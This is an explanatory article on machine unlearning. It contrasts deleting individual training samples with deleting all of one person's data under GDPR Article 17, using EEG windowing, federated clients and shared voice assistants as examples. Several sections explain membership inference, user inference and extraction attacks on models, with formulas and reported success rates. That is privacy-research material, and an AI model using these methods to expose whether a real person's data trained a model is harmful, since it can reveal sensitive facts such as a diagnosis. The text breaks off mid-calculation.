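# Deleting a person or deleting samples: user-level and sample-level machine unlearning

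## Training data, deletion and the retrained model

Machine unlearning is the attempt to make a trained model behave as if it had never been trained on part of its data. The computer scientists Cao and Yang coined the term in 2015, and much of the early research responded to privacy laws that let people request the erasure of their data. Sample-level deletion removes the influence of particular training records, such as emails, images or a few seconds of sensor readings. User-level deletion removes the influence of every record that a dataset assigns to one user, usually identified by an account or a participant number. Most experiments delete samples, but people who ask a company to erase their data usually want all of it deleted.

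Under Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR; *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016), a person can have an organisation erase their personal data "without undue delay" if at least one of six grounds applies. One ground is that the person has withdrawn consent and the organisation has no other legal basis for using the data. There are five exceptions, including when the data is needed for legal claims or for scientific research that the erasure would seriously impair.

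The right to erasure is among the most frequently exercised data protection rights, according to the European Data Protection Board's survey *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026). The survey lists deletion from back-ups among the recurring problems at the 764 organisations that replied. The regulation may change. EU governments agreed their position on a package of amendments in October 2026, though they want to keep the existing definition of personal data, as White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

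Suppose a clinic records a patient's brain activity for an hour by electroencephalography (EEG), which measures voltages through electrodes on the scalp, and uses the recording to help train a model to detect signs of Parkinson's disease. Software cuts the recording into overlapping two-second windows, with a new one starting every second, which produces 3,599 training records. This windowing is ordinary practice. *Window leakage in clinical EEG machine learning* (Aggul, 2026) uses the same method on two minutes of EEG from each of 149 adults and keeps 17,056 windows, about 114 per person. Some months after the recording, the clinic's patient withdraws her consent and asks the clinic to erase her data.

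### What training leaves in a model

The clinic can easily delete the recording, since it knows where the file is, but removing the recording's influence from the model is harder. A neural network is a long list of numbers, its parameters, which start out at random values. The training program measures how wrong the model's outputs are on a small batch of records, slightly adjusts every parameter in the direction that reduces the error, then repeats this with the next batch, often going through the whole dataset many times. After training, the model runs on its parameters alone, so wiping the recording from every disk the clinic owns does not change the model's outputs. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes removing a source record from removing its influence on whatever a developer built from it.

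Some systems can delete a person's data by subtracting that person's contribution. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (2026) gives the example of a program that publishes the sum of n numbers, where deleting one number takes a single subtraction. Anyone who saw the total before and after can work out the deleted number, so even a perfect deletion can expose it. The patient's contribution to a neural network can't be subtracted this way, because the size and direction of each nudge depend on the current parameters, which depend on all the earlier batches. If one of the patient's windows had been missing from the third batch, every later nudge would have been slightly different.

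In *Machine Unlearning in 2024*, Liu (2024) points out that policymakers did not have deep learning in mind when they created the right to erasure. Liu notes that the right is quite workable where a provider keeps its data in a structured form, as when Google removes links from its search index.

Researchers can measure the trace that a single record leaves, at least in principle. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, use a memorization score that Feldman proposed in 2020. Train many models on the full dataset D, train many more on D without record i, and compare how often the two groups get that record right:

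mem(i) = Pr[f(xᵢ) = yᵢ, training on D] − Pr[f(xᵢ) = yᵢ, training on D without i]

Here xᵢ is the input (a window of EEG, say), yᵢ is its correct label in the dataset, and f is a model produced by one run of training. If 95% of the models that trained on a window label it correctly, and 60% of the models that did not train on it do, the score is 0.95 − 0.60 = 0.35. Typical records tend to score close to zero, because a model would label them correctly even without training on them, while unusual records score high. For example, if someone has labelled a photograph of a cat as a chair, a model will answer "chair" only if it trained on that photograph. Training on one record can also change a model's answer about another. This effect is called cross-influence, and the same subtraction can measure it.

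### The retrained model

With enough time and money, the clinic could discard its model and train a new one without the patient's data. The training records it wants to delete are the forget set, and the rest are the retain set. A model trained from scratch on only the retain set is called the retrained model, and unlearning research since Cao and Yang has treated it as the standard for a successful deletion. Retraining may be practical for the clinic, since the largest of Aggul's neural networks has only 227,667 parameters. It is much less practical to retrain a large language model for every erasure request, so most of the field is looking for a way to reach the same result with less computation.

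A model retrained without the patient's data will probably still classify many of the patient's windows correctly, because it learned what Parkinson's looks like from other people. Triantafillou and colleagues say that deletion removes only the additional knowledge the model gained from training on the forget set. They would like to call this "untraining" and keep "unlearning" for removing a whole concept or behaviour, such as knowledge that would help someone build a weapon. Most researchers still use "unlearning" for both.

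Chance complicates the comparison. The starting values and the order of the batches are random, so two runs on the same retain set give slightly different models, and "the" retrained model is really a whole distribution of possible models. Exact unlearning requires the deletion procedure to produce that same distribution:

U(A(D), F, D) has the same distribution as A(D ∖ F)

A is the training procedure, D is the full training data, F is the forget set, and D ∖ F is the retain set. U is the unlearning procedure, which starts from the existing model A(D) and may also use the data. Retraining from scratch on D ∖ F trivially satisfies the definition.

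Approximate unlearning relaxes equality to closeness, within limits that two numbers set, ε (epsilon) and δ (delta). For every set W of possible models, both of these must hold:

Pr[A(D ∖ F) ∈ W] ≤ e^ε × Pr[U(A(D), F, D) ∈ W] + δ

Pr[U(A(D), F, D) ∈ W] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D ∖ F) ∈ W] + δ

Each probability is the chance that a procedure produces a model in W. Let W be the set of all models that label the patient's first window as Parkinson's, and suppose that retraining produces such a model 20% of the time. With ε = 0.1, the factor e^ε is about 1.105, so the unlearning procedure must produce such a model between 18.1% and 22.1% of the time. The allowance δ widens this range slightly. If ε and δ are both zero, the procedure is exact. The definition takes its form from differential privacy, an older way of limiting how much one unit of data can affect a result.

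Liu asks how small ε should be and who should decide. Mathematics does not settle either question. He also notes that many of the proofs cover only convex models, a simple class that excludes deep networks. For deep networks, researchers mostly adjust the trained model using a plausible method, then test how close the result is to a retrained model.

Such tests can take a lot of work. In a 2023 competition that Liu describes, entrants had to turn a model trained on face images into 512 unlearned models, which the organisers compared with 512 secretly retrained ones. On the competition's score, the retrained models reached about 0.19, the winning entry about 0.12, and a simple baseline about 0.06. *MUBox* (Li, Thuraisingham and Wei, 2025) later compared 23 methods, two exact and 21 approximate, and found that even competition winners did well in some scenarios and poorly in others. How far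 to trust a claim that an approximate method has deleted something therefore depends on how the method was tested.

### Membership inference and how to read its score

The usual test of unlearning is membership inference, an attack in which someone who can query a model tries to work out whether certain data was in its training set. Models tend to have slightly lower error or higher confidence on records they trained on than on new ones. The attacker turns this difference into a score and guesses "member" whenever the score passes a threshold. The attack can target a single record or a person's data as a whole.

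Revealing that a patient's data was in the training set can harm them, even if the attacker never sees any of the diagnoses or heart recordings in it. *Membership Inference Attacks Expose Participation Privacy in ECG Foundation Encoders* (Wang, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2026), a study of models of heart recordings, explains that membership may reveal that someone visited a particular hospital, took part in a study, or belongs to a group with a stigmatised condition.

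Researchers usually report the power of such an attack as an AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of members the attacker correctly identifies against the share of non-members the attacker wrongly flags, as the score threshold changes. The AUROC equals the chance that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. For example, if two members score 0.9 and 0.4 and two non-members score 0.6 and 0.2, the member scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 75%. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect attack gives 100%.

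*Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) describes an attack on a small language model with 140 million parameters, trained on 7 million examples. The attacker trained up to 256 reference models, which are extra models used to establish what an ordinary score looks like. The attack's AUROC stayed below 70%, and doubling the reference models from 128 to 256 improved it by only 0.2%.

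A middling AUROC can hide poor protection for some people, because it averages over everyone. An attack that recognises one member in ten with certainty and guesses about the rest has an AUROC of 55%, which looks close to harmless, but the people it recognises have no protection at all. Many studies therefore add a second figure. *AudioTrace* (2026), for example, also reports the share of members an attack identifies when it wrongly flags only 5% of non-members. At that rate, random guessing would identify 5% of members.

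A high AUROC can also mislead. *Membership Inference Attacks against Large Audio Language Models* (2026) tested attacks on pairs of datasets that both came from training data, so membership could not explain any difference between them. Some pairs still gave an AUROC of 100%, because the attack was distinguishing the two datasets by differences in the recordings themselves. Wang and colleagues took their non-members from other heart datasets and acknowledge that differences in equipment may account for part of their results. An AUROC is easiest to trust when members and non-members come from the same source and differ only in whether the model trained on them.

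To test deletion, Li and colleagues run a membership inference attack on the forget set after unlearning and measure the share of records it classifies as unseen. If the attack still identifies forget-set records more easily than it could with a retrained model, some trace of them has survived. If it fails, a better attack might still succeed. Xu and colleagues stress that exact unlearning requires the unlearned and retrained models to have the same distribution, and no finite set of queries can establish that.

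### A person asks, and the definition deletes a data point

Article 17 gives its right to a person, but definitions of unlearning often start from a single training example. *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (Cianfarani and Cohen, 2026) follows earlier work in defining exact unlearning for the removal of one labelled example (xᵢ, yᵢ). Its model of how people make requests relates that example to an individual i, so each person has one data point. This simplification is reasonable for studying how the choice of requests affects a model's accuracy. It would fit a study that kept a single row of measurements per participant, but not one that recorded an hour of EEG from each, because a recording that long usually yields many training examples.

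Cianfarani and Cohen note that researchers often evaluate unlearning methods by deleting uniformly random samples, although there is no reason to expect real requests to be random. Li and colleagues criticise the field for concentrating on random samples and entire classes. Their own benchmark adds harder cases, such as records that the model fits best or worst and records that an attacker has poisoned, but none of its six scenarios deletes all of one person's data.

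The forget set F can be any part of the training data, including all 3,599 of the patient's windows. But the definition has no rule for what F should contain, so a deletion is judged only against the set that somebody chose.

Suppose the clinic picks 360 of the patient's windows at random, as a typical experiment would, and retrains its model from scratch without them. The deletion is exact under the definition, but the new model has still trained on her other 3,239 windows, which are in the retain set, so it is unclear what she has gained.

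## What counts as a sample and what counts as a person's data

The clinic deletes 360 of the patient's 3,599 windows at random, which removes a tenth of her training records but only about a hundredth of her recording. Every second of the hour except the first and the last lies in two overlapping windows, so it leaves the training data only if the clinic deletes both. The chance of that is roughly 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, so the clinic can expect to remove about 36 seconds of EEG and leave the other 59 minutes and 24 seconds in the retain set.

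A researcher could report this as a 10% deletion by counting windows, and the patient could call it 1% by counting seconds. Both figures are accurate, but both are far below the full deletion she asked for.

### Units of deletion

A deletion request can cover anything from one reading to everything a model has learned about a person. The table lists the main units of deletion. One of them, the client, is a participant in federated learning, in which several devices or organisations train a shared model without pooling their raw data.

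| Unit | What the forget set contains | What can stay in training |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Every record containing one reading, such as the voltage at an electrode at one instant | The readings before and after it |
| Window | One segment of a longer recording | The same readings, in overlapping windows |
| Document | One email, photograph or recording, with all its segments | Copies of it, and the person's other documents |
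| Account | Everything under one username, email address or participant number | The same person's other accounts |
| Person | Everything one human being supplied, under any name | What other people wrote about them |
| Federated-learning client | Everything on one device or at one organisation | The same person's records at other clients |
| Class | Every record with a given label, such as all pictures of cats | The same person's records with other labels |
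| Entity | Everything about a named person, whoever wrote it | What the person wrote about other things |

In sample-level deletion, a sample is usually a window or a document. In *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 180 papers and found that requests to forget particular stretches of text are the most common. A growing number of papers present methods for removing an entity instead, usually by collecting samples about it and deleting them.

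Some of these units include data from many people. *Statistical Roughness-Informed Machine Unlearning* (2026) deletes 10% of the training data from each of four datasets, choosing the records at random, by class, or by a ranking meant to produce a worst case. One dataset, MNIST, contains handwritten digits, so deleting a class might mean deleting every seven. That removes some of the data from many writers but leaves their other digits. Another dataset, UCI Adult, comes from a census and has one row per adult, so deleting a random row deletes everything the dataset holds on one person. The same procedure can therefore be sample-level deletion in one dataset and user-level deletion in another.

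Researchers in differential privacy also have to choose the unit of data that their guarantees cover. NIST, the US standards agency, gives a single transaction or a single row as examples of an event in its glossary entry on *event-level privacy*. A guarantee for one event protects a person with many events much less. *Element Level Differential Privacy* (2019) illustrates this with someone who says "Hello!" over and over. If ε is 0.1, one event can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^0.1, or about 1.1. For 50 repetitions, the limit is e^5, or about 148, which gives almost no protection. The paper proposes a unit between the event and the whole user: whether someone has any data of a certain kind, however many times it occurs.

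### Who counts as a user

"User" sounds like another word for "person", but in a dataset it means whatever the builder decided to group records by. Kandpal, Pillutla and colleagues (2023), in *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models*, tested whether an attacker could find out whose text had gone into a language model. They used three collections, with a different kind of user in each:

- In the Reddit comments, a user is a username. There are 5,194 of them, with a median of 144 records each.
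- In the emails from the energy company Enron, a user is a sender's email address. There are 136, with a median of 279 records.
- In the news articles, a user is a website's domain name. There are 2,839, with a median of 87 records and a maximum of 24,480.

Kandpal and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the news collection does not strictly have users. They treat each domain as a user because its articles have something in common, which is reasonable for testing whether an attack can detect shared style and subject matter. But a "user-level" result on this data is about publishers. Deleting one user could mean deleting the work of every reporter at a newspaper, while the work of a freelancer who writes for five newspapers is spread across five users.

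*Towards Federated Foundation Models* (Charles, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) introduces Dataset Grouper, a tool that splits an existing dataset into groups by whatever rule its operator writes. Charles and colleagues compare ten text datasets, grouped by web domain, encyclopedia article, book, account or role in a play. The Shakespeare dataset has 715 groups, one for each role, so a single author is treated as 715 users. Their version of C4, a large crawl of the web, has 15.6 million groups because they split it by domain, though they note that they could have split it by article. Almost any grouping with realistic differences between groups is enough for simulating federated learning, which was their aim, but it would be a poor way to decide whose data to erase.

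Two datasets of the same shape can have different kinds of user. *Privacy Risks in Time Series Forecasting* (Johansson, Olsson and colleagues, 2025) studied models that predict the next few readings in a series. It used 100 series of EEG and 100 of electricity use, each cut to 15,000 readings. An EEG series covers one minute of one person's brain activity, while an electricity series covers about 20 months of hourly consumption by a household, which may contain several people. The paper calls the source of either kind of series an "individual".

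Suppose someone posts on Reddit under two names and asks for their data to be erased. The developer finds one of the names, deletes every comment under it and retrains from scratch. This is exact user-level deletion, but all the comments under the other name are still in the retain set, and nothing in the dataset indicates the omission. Dataset Grouper could not have detected this either, because it assigns each example to a group independently of the others. Charles and colleagues designed it this way so that it could handle billions of examples. Linking the two accounts would take extra information or a comparison of their posts.

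The same thing happens on a larger scale in federated learning. Suri, Kanani and colleagues (2022), in *Subject Membership Inference Attacks in Federated Learning*, distinguish the individual record, the federated-learning user and the data subject, the person the data is about. When the clients are mobile phones, each usually has one owner, so the distinction between user and data subject hardly matters, but several hospitals or retailers may hold records about the same person. If the clinic's patient had also attended two hospitals in the same federation, deleting the clinic as a client would erase all its other patients' records there and leave hers at both hospitals.

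When a household shares a smart speaker, the error goes the other way, and one account covers too many people. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 02/2021 on virtual voice assistants* (2021) distinguishes registered users, who bought the assistant or set up the account, from people who knowingly talk to somebody else's assistant and from accidental users, who set it off without realising. A family's speaker may record all of these people under the one account. *Privacy threats in intimate relationships* (2020) observes that designers often treat a household as a single unit for sharing information, and that people often share devices that designers think of as personal.

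If the account holder of a shared speaker asks for everything to be deleted, deletion by account also erases the recordings of the children, the partner and last week's guests. If one of the guests asks, there may be no account or profile in the guest's name, and deleting the household's account would erase far more than the guest's data. The EDPB says that all users, registered or not, should be able to delete the data concerning them without prejudice to the other users' rights. Deletion by account cannot meet both requirements for a shared speaker.

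Sorting the recordings by voice would help, but it raises its own privacy problem. The guidelines warn that recognising one person's voice may involve recording the vocal characteristics of others in the household, so that the software can tell them apart. Even after a perfect sort, some records would still belong to more than one person. *It's My Data Too* (2025) similarly points out that an email may contain private information about both its sender and its recipients.

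### Overlapping windows

Even when everyone agrees whose recording it is, overlapping windows make it harder to delete only part of it. The patient's windows overlap in pairs, but forecasting models often train on windows that overlap much more. Each training record contains a run of past readings (the input) and the run of readings that the model should learn to predict from it (the target). As the window slides along the recording, a reading appears first in a target and later in an input.

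It is therefore not enough to delete the windows whose targets fall in the unwanted interval. Shi, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On Unlearning for Time-Series Forecasting*, define what they call the strict temporal deletion closure, which contains every window that touches the interval at any point. Let ℓ be the number of input steps and h the number of steps to forecast. The window with its forecast starting at time t then covers

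I(t) = [t − ℓ, t + h)

The square bracket means that the first time is included, and the round one means that the last is not. If J is the interval to be deleted and D is the full training data, the forget set is

F(J) = {windows t in D for which I(t) overlaps J}

A single shared reading, whether in the input or the target, is enough to put a window in F(J).

The numbers Johansson and colleagues use make a good worked example. Each series has 15,000 readings, the input is 100 steps, the forecast is 20 steps, and a new window starts at every reading (a stride of 1). A window is therefore 120 readings long, which gives

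- windows in the series: 15,000 − 120 + 1 = 14,881
- windows containing a given interior reading: 120
- windows touching 50 consecutive interior readings: 50 + 120 − 1 = 169

An interior reading has at least 119 readings on each side. Readings nearer the ends lie in fewer windows, and the first and last readings lie in only one each.

Suppose the person wants readings 7,001 to 7,050 deleted, which span a fifth of a second in the EEG data. The 169 windows that start anywhere from reading 6,882 to reading 7,050 each contain at least one of these readings. Deleting only the windows whose targets include any of them would remove 69 windows and leave 100, so the model would still train on the unwanted readings as inputs. Deleting all 169 windows removes the 50 readings from every training record.

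The closure also leaves neighbouring readings in fewer windows. Reading 7,000, which nobody asked to delete, used to be in 120 windows and is now in one, though no reading outside the interval disappears completely. The closure removes 1.1% of the windows to delete 0.3% of the readings, which seems a small loss for a clean deletion.

Compare this with deleting windows at random. Suppose the developer tosses a coin for each of the 14,881 windows and deletes it on heads. About half of them go, which sounds drastic. But a given interior reading disappears only if all 120 of its windows come up heads, and the probability of that is

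(1/2)^120 = 2^−120 ≈ 7.5 × 10^−37

Only the few readings at either end have a realistic chance of disappearing. On average, the coin tosses remove about two of the 15,000 readings, and there is a one in four chance that they remove none. With a badly chosen forget set, a developer could delete 14,756 windows, or 99% of the total, without removing any readings, because the remaining 125 windows, placed end to end, cover the whole series.

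Random deletion reduces the number of training windows that contain each reading, from 120 to about 60 in the coin-toss case, which may weaken the reading's influence. But to remove a particular fifth of a second, the forget set must include the closure of that interval, and to remove the whole recording, it must include all 14,881 windows, which only deletion by user guarantees.

Shi and colleagues also propose RDTU, a method for deleting an interval without retraining. It estimates what a retrained model would forecast for each affected window, then trains the existing model towards those estimates. The estimates come from a low-compute mathematical approximation of the network, fitted to the retain set, plus a correction from a small generative model.

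RDTU was tested on air pollution, road traffic, EEG and body movement data, using ten series or subjects from each dataset and three deletion requests for each. On the EEG data, an attacker tried to distinguish deleted intervals from ones the model had never seen. The attacker's AUROC was 63.9% against the original model and 52.4% after RDTU, about the same as for a retrained model. RDTU took 2.3 seconds and retraining took 8.9.

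The comparison with older methods shows that the attack alone can be misleading. NegGrad+, which raises the model's error on the forget set while keeping it low on the retain set, scored a respectable 52.6% on the same attack, but it did so by badly damaging the model. Its forecasts on the deleted windows differed from the retrained model's by about 102% of the data's standard deviation, compared with 3.8% for RDTU. On the EEG data, all six methods compared with RDTU ended up further from the retrained model than the original model had been before any deletion (5.2%).

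These experiments cannot measure how well RDTU would delete all of a person's data. Shi and colleagues trained a separate model for each series or subject, so deleting a whole series or subject would leave nothing in the retain set. In the pollution and traffic data, each series comes from a monitoring site or a road sensor, so there is no person to delete.

### When a smaller deletion is the right one

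People do not always want everything erased. *FAME* (Savelli, La Quatra and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who wants their contact details deleted but their professional achievements kept. Its benchmark contains 1,000 invented film professionals with 20 facts about each, including an address, a phone number and an email address. One version tests the deletion of whole identities, and another tests the deletion of some of a person's facts while keeping others.

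Some products already let users choose how much of their data to delete. Amazon's *Review Your Alexa History*, a help page for its voice assistant, explains how to find recordings by individual entry, date range, device or profile, and how to delete the whole history at once. It warns that deleting recordings may degrade the service, which is one reason a customer might prefer to delete a single embarrassing request and keep the rest. To offer the same options for a trained model, a developer would have to turn each choice into a forget set.

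When someone uploads the wrong file, the natural unit to delete is the document. Someone who uploads a tax return instead of a CV wants the tax return gone, along with every segment the software cut from it and anything made directly from it. The EDPB says that voice assistant providers should be able to delete both a recording and its transcription on request. The same reasoning applies where privacy is not the issue. If a sensor was faulty for an afternoon, an engineer would want to remove that afternoon's readings, along with anything made directly from them, and keep the rest of the year's data.

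A leaked password is trickier. Suppose an employee emails a password to a colleague, and their company later fine-tunes a language model on its staff's emails. Deleting that one email may not be enough, since, as *It's My Data Too* notes, the same secret can occur in several. The colleague may have quoted the password in a reply. Deleting everything the employee ever sent would erase years of harmless messages and still miss the reply. What she needs is a forget set of every record containing the password, whoever sent it. (She should also change the password.)

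When a person withdraws consent for one session, the unit to delete is larger than a document but smaller than all of that person's data. Suppose the clinic's patient had come in for three recordings and wants only the second deleted, because she was ill when she made it. If the software cuts each recording into windows separately, the clinic can delete just the windows from the second session. If it joins the recordings end to end before cutting them, some windows will straddle the joins, and the closure has to include those too. The patient's two-second windows produce one straddling window at each join, while the 120-reading windows of the forecasting example would produce 119. The retrained model will still have learned from her other two sessions, as she wanted.

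## The attacker who holds a record and the attacker who knows the person

Whether deleting 360 windows helps the clinic's patient depends on what an attacker already has. An attacker with a single window can test whether it was in the training data, and deleting that window may be enough to stop them. An attacker with a copy of the whole recording can test all 3,599 windows together. Another may have none of the clinic's data, only a new EEG the patient had elsewhere last week, and may try to use it to work out whether the clinic's model was trained on her data.

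### Three games and an extraction attack

Researchers often write such attacks as games, in which a referee trains a model and an attacker tries to guess something about its training data. *SoK* (2022) collects many attacks in this form (the initials stand for "systematization of knowledge", a kind of survey). Three of the games go like this:

1. The referee picks some people at random and trains a model on their records.
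2. The referee tosses a coin to choose between someone in the training data and someone outside it.
3. The referee hands the attacker some of the chosen person's data.
4. The attacker sends inputs to the model, looks at the outputs and guesses how the coin landed.

Luck alone wins half the rounds, so an attack succeeds only if it does clearly better than that over many rounds. The games differ in what the attacker receives at step 3:

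- In record-level membership inference, it is one record. The attacker asks whether the model trained on that record.
- In user-level membership inference, it is a collection of one user's records. If the user was in the training data, these are records that the model trained on. The attacker asks whether the user was in the training data.
- In user inference, it is a few fresh samples, such as emails that the person wrote to somebody else. None of them need have been in the training data. The attacker asks whether the model trained on anything from this person.

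*SoK* attributes interest in user-level membership inference partly to the GDPR. The user-level game is easier for the attacker to win than the record-level game because the records in the group were either all in the training data or all out of it, so each one gives the attacker more evidence about the whole group.

Suri and colleagues study a version of user inference for federated learning. Their attacker tries to determine whether the training data came from a mix of people that includes the target, and doesn't need an actual training record to do so. The task resembles authorship attribution, which means working out who wrote a text, but in user inference the attacker already knows who wrote the text and wants to learn about the model's training data.

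An extraction attacker wants the model to reproduce training data the attacker has never seen. According to Kandpal and colleagues, Carlini and colleagues did this in 2021 by having the language model GPT-2 generate a large amount of text, then using membership inference to pick out the passages it had copied from its training data. Names and email addresses can be extracted even if they appear only once in the training data, according to *Beyond PII* (2025), a study of how people try to protect themselves from what language models can infer about them.

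### What each attacker learns

An attacker who already holds a record knows what is in it. Winning the record-level game tells them only that the record was in a particular training set, and how much this matters depends on who else is in the set. Domingo-Ferrer (2025) points out in *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* that if everyone in the training data has the same disease, membership reveals the diagnosis, even if the dataset has no column for it.

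Membership in the clinic's training set does not settle whether the patient has Parkinson's, because a model that detects the disease needs EEG from people with and without it. But suppose half the people in the training data have Parkinson's, and the attacker had thought there was a 1% chance that she did. Learning that she is a member raises this to 50%. If the clinic also trained a model on only diagnosed patients, to predict how fast the disease progresses, membership in that training set would confirm that she has it.

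In the user-level game, the attacker learns the same kind of fact, usually with more confidence. The test can also help the patient, because she or an auditor acting for her could use a copy of her recording to check whether the clinic's model still shows signs of having been trained on it.

User inference is more worrying because the attacker needs less information. An employer or a former partner is unlikely to have the clinic's file but may well have years of someone's emails. If a company had fine-tuned a language model on messages from a support group for a rare disease, those emails might be enough to reveal that the person belonged to the group. *SoK*'s games do not rank these harms, but *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) suggests a ranking by saying that membership inference would be far more concerning if it worked with substantially less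 information about the individual.

Extraction reveals the content of the training data, but not everything a model memorises is private. Much of a medical note is standard wording that appears in thousands of others. *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026) separates this shared wording from text that reveals something about a patient. It also measures whether a model reveals a sensitive diagnosis without repeating the note word for word.

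Sample-level deletion can work well against the extraction of a specific text, such as the employee's leaked password. Once the developer has removed the influence of every record containing the password, the model can't reproduce it, even though the model retains information about the employee's writing style.

### Recognising someone from new emails

Kandpal and colleagues built a user inference attack for language models that have been through fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, specialised dataset. A language model gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens that actually occur gives the probability of a whole text. The attack works as follows:

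1. Collect m texts by the target, x⁽¹⁾ to x⁽ᵐ⁾.
2. Find the probability p_θ that the fine-tuned model gives to each text.
3. Find the probability p_ref that a reference model gives to each text. The reference is a similar model that has not trained on the target's data, such as the same model before fine-tuning.
4. Take the logarithm of the ratio for each text, and average over the texts:

T = (1/m) × Σ log [p_θ(x⁽ⁱ⁾) / p_ref(x⁽ⁱ⁾)]

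5. Guess that the person's data was in the fine-tuning set if T is above a chosen threshold.

Suppose the attacker has two emails. The fine-tuned model gives them log-probabilities of −210 and −95, and the reference model gives them −222 and −99. The differences are 12 and 4, so T is 8. If the threshold is 5, the attacker guesses that the model was trained on this person's data.

The reference model is there because some texts are easier to predict than others. Any model will assign a fairly high probability to "See you on Monday" and a very low one to a list of serial numbers, whether or not it trained on them. Subtracting the reference score removes much of this difference and leaves the effect of fine-tuning.

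In principle, an attacker could train many models with the person's data and many without it, and see which group the target model resembles. This would take far too much compute for a large language model. Kandpal and colleagues instead test an easier question, whether the fine-tuned model or the reference model is more likely to have produced a set of the person's texts. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, shows that the likelihood ratio is the most powerful test for that question. The easier question is a good substitute for the original only if a person's texts resemble each other more than they resemble other people's. The formula also treats the texts as independent, which emails in the same thread are not.

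The experiments used the 125-million-parameter and 1.3-billion-parameter versions of GPT-Neo, a family of language models released in 2021. Kandpal and colleagues split the users of each dataset into two groups and fine-tuned the models on texts from only one group. They also held back 10% of every user's texts for the attacker. The attack therefore compared new texts by people in the training data with new texts by people outside it, all from the same source.

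The AUROC against the smaller model was 88% for the Enron emails, 66% for the news sites and 56% for the Reddit comments. The Enron set has few senders, each with a sizeable share of the data, and emails contain names and signatures. A large share and distinctive text both make a person easier to recognise, which a simplified mathematical analysis in the paper also predicts.

The attacker does not need many texts. With one text per user, the AUROC was 73.2% for Enron and 62.0% for the news sites, and the news figure rose to 68.1% with 50 articles per site. When Kandpal and colleagues inserted the same ten tokens into every comment by a Reddit user, the AUROC rose from 56% to 65%, so a habitual sign-off could make someone easier to detect.

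The attack looks weaker if false accusations matter. When it wrongly flagged 5% of the Enron senders outside the training data, it correctly flagged 27.9% of those inside. When it wrongly flagged 1%, it correctly flagged 4.4%, though this figure is rough because there were so few senders.

The attack works because of a kind of overfitting in which the model does better on new texts by the people it trained on than on texts by other people. In ordinary overfitting, a model does better on its training records than on new ones. As fine-tuning continued, the model's error on held-back texts by the people it had trained on kept falling, while its error on texts by everyone else rose. The model had learned things that carry over from one email to the next, such as a person's vocabulary, subjects and contacts. The wider the gap between the two errors, the better the attack worked, with a rank correlation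 of at least 99.4% on each dataset.

A larger model did not make the attack easier. On the news articles, the AUROC was 65.3% for the 1.3-billion-parameter model and 65.8% for the smaller one. The larger model was better at predicting everyone's text, so the gap between the two groups of sites barely changed. Both models are tiny by 2026 standards, so how well the attack would work on a current large model is still an open question.

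A more recent attack requires only a person's name and some related names as clues. Zhu and Yang (2026), in *Have You Ever Seen Them?*, gave language models the name and up to 20 clues, then asked who the person was. They repeated the question with the clues reordered or some left out, and measured how similar the answers were. A model that knows the person should give consistent answers. On OpenLLaMA-7B, the attack reached an AUROC of 97%.

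This score probably overstates the danger to a private person. The members were subjects of Wikipedia articles, and Zhu and Yang invented the non-members by joining halves of two real names. A real person's clues all came from one article, while an invented person's came from many unrelated ones. A model might answer more consistently about the real people just because their clues fit together. The attack also targets people described in the training data, who may not have written any of it.

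### Twenty people and 64 shadow models

Johansson and colleagues compared record-level and user-level attacks on the same forecasting models. For each dataset, they trained the model on series from 20 of the 100 people or households, used 20 more to decide when to stop training, and kept another 20 as non-members. The attacker could use data from the other 40.

The attacker trained 64 shadow models, which imitate the target model and show how it behaves with and without particular data. In the stronger version of the attack, each shadow model trained on a random half of the 40 users whose membership was in question, so about 32 had trained on any given user and about 32 had not. LiRA, one of the attacks, compares the target model's forecast for a record with the forecasts of both groups and scores how much more it resembles those of the models that trained on the user. To test a user, the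 attacker multiplies the scores of all the user's records.

On the EEG data, LiRA identified 7.4% of the records used to train N-HiTS, a recent forecasting model, while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the others. In all five runs, when the same attack pooled each person's records, it identified all 20 people in the training data and wrongly flagged nobody.

The results for other data and models were less extreme. Each figure in the table is the best average result from any of the attacks tested, so figures in the same row may come from different attacks. The weaker attacker trained shadow models only on the 40 other users. LSTM is an older kind of neural network for sequences.

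| Data and model | Records found, stronger attacker (0.1% of others wrongly flagged) | Users found, stronger attacker (none wrongly flagged) | Users found, weaker attacker (none wrongly flagged) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEG, N-HiTS | 23.3% | 100% | 42% |
| EEG, LSTM | 3.8% | 41% | 19% |
| Electricity, N-HiTS | 6.7% | 73% | 13% |
| Electricity, LSTM | 4.8% | 38% | 9% |

The stronger attacker is hard to imagine outside a laboratory, since it has complete data on all 40 candidates and only has to identify which 20 were in the training set. An attacker who could not train shadow models on the candidates did much worse. With only 20 non-members per run, an attack that wrongly flags none of them could still have an underlying false-alarm rate of a few per cent.

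Training on so few people also makes the attacks easier. N-HiTS had a relative error of 0.139 on the people it had trained on and 0.223 on non-members, even though Johansson and colleagues stopped training early to limit overfitting. In a further test on the electricity data, the attacks became less successful as the number of households grew, so a clinic with thousands of patients might be less exposed.

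The non-member records all came from people outside the training data, so an attacker could win some rounds of the record-level game by recognising the person rather than the record. This matters for sample-level deletion, where the person's other records remain in the training data. A stricter test would compare a training window with an unseen window from the same person.

Johansson and colleagues also tested attackers who had only some of a person's records, from 5% upwards. Detection improved with more records but was already strong with a small fraction. This sounds like an attacker who needs only a few seconds of the EEG, but the windows overlap so much that it is nothing of the kind. Each interior reading is in 120 windows. If the attacker receives a random 5% of the windows, the probability that a given reading is in none of them is about

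0.95^120 ≈ 0.002

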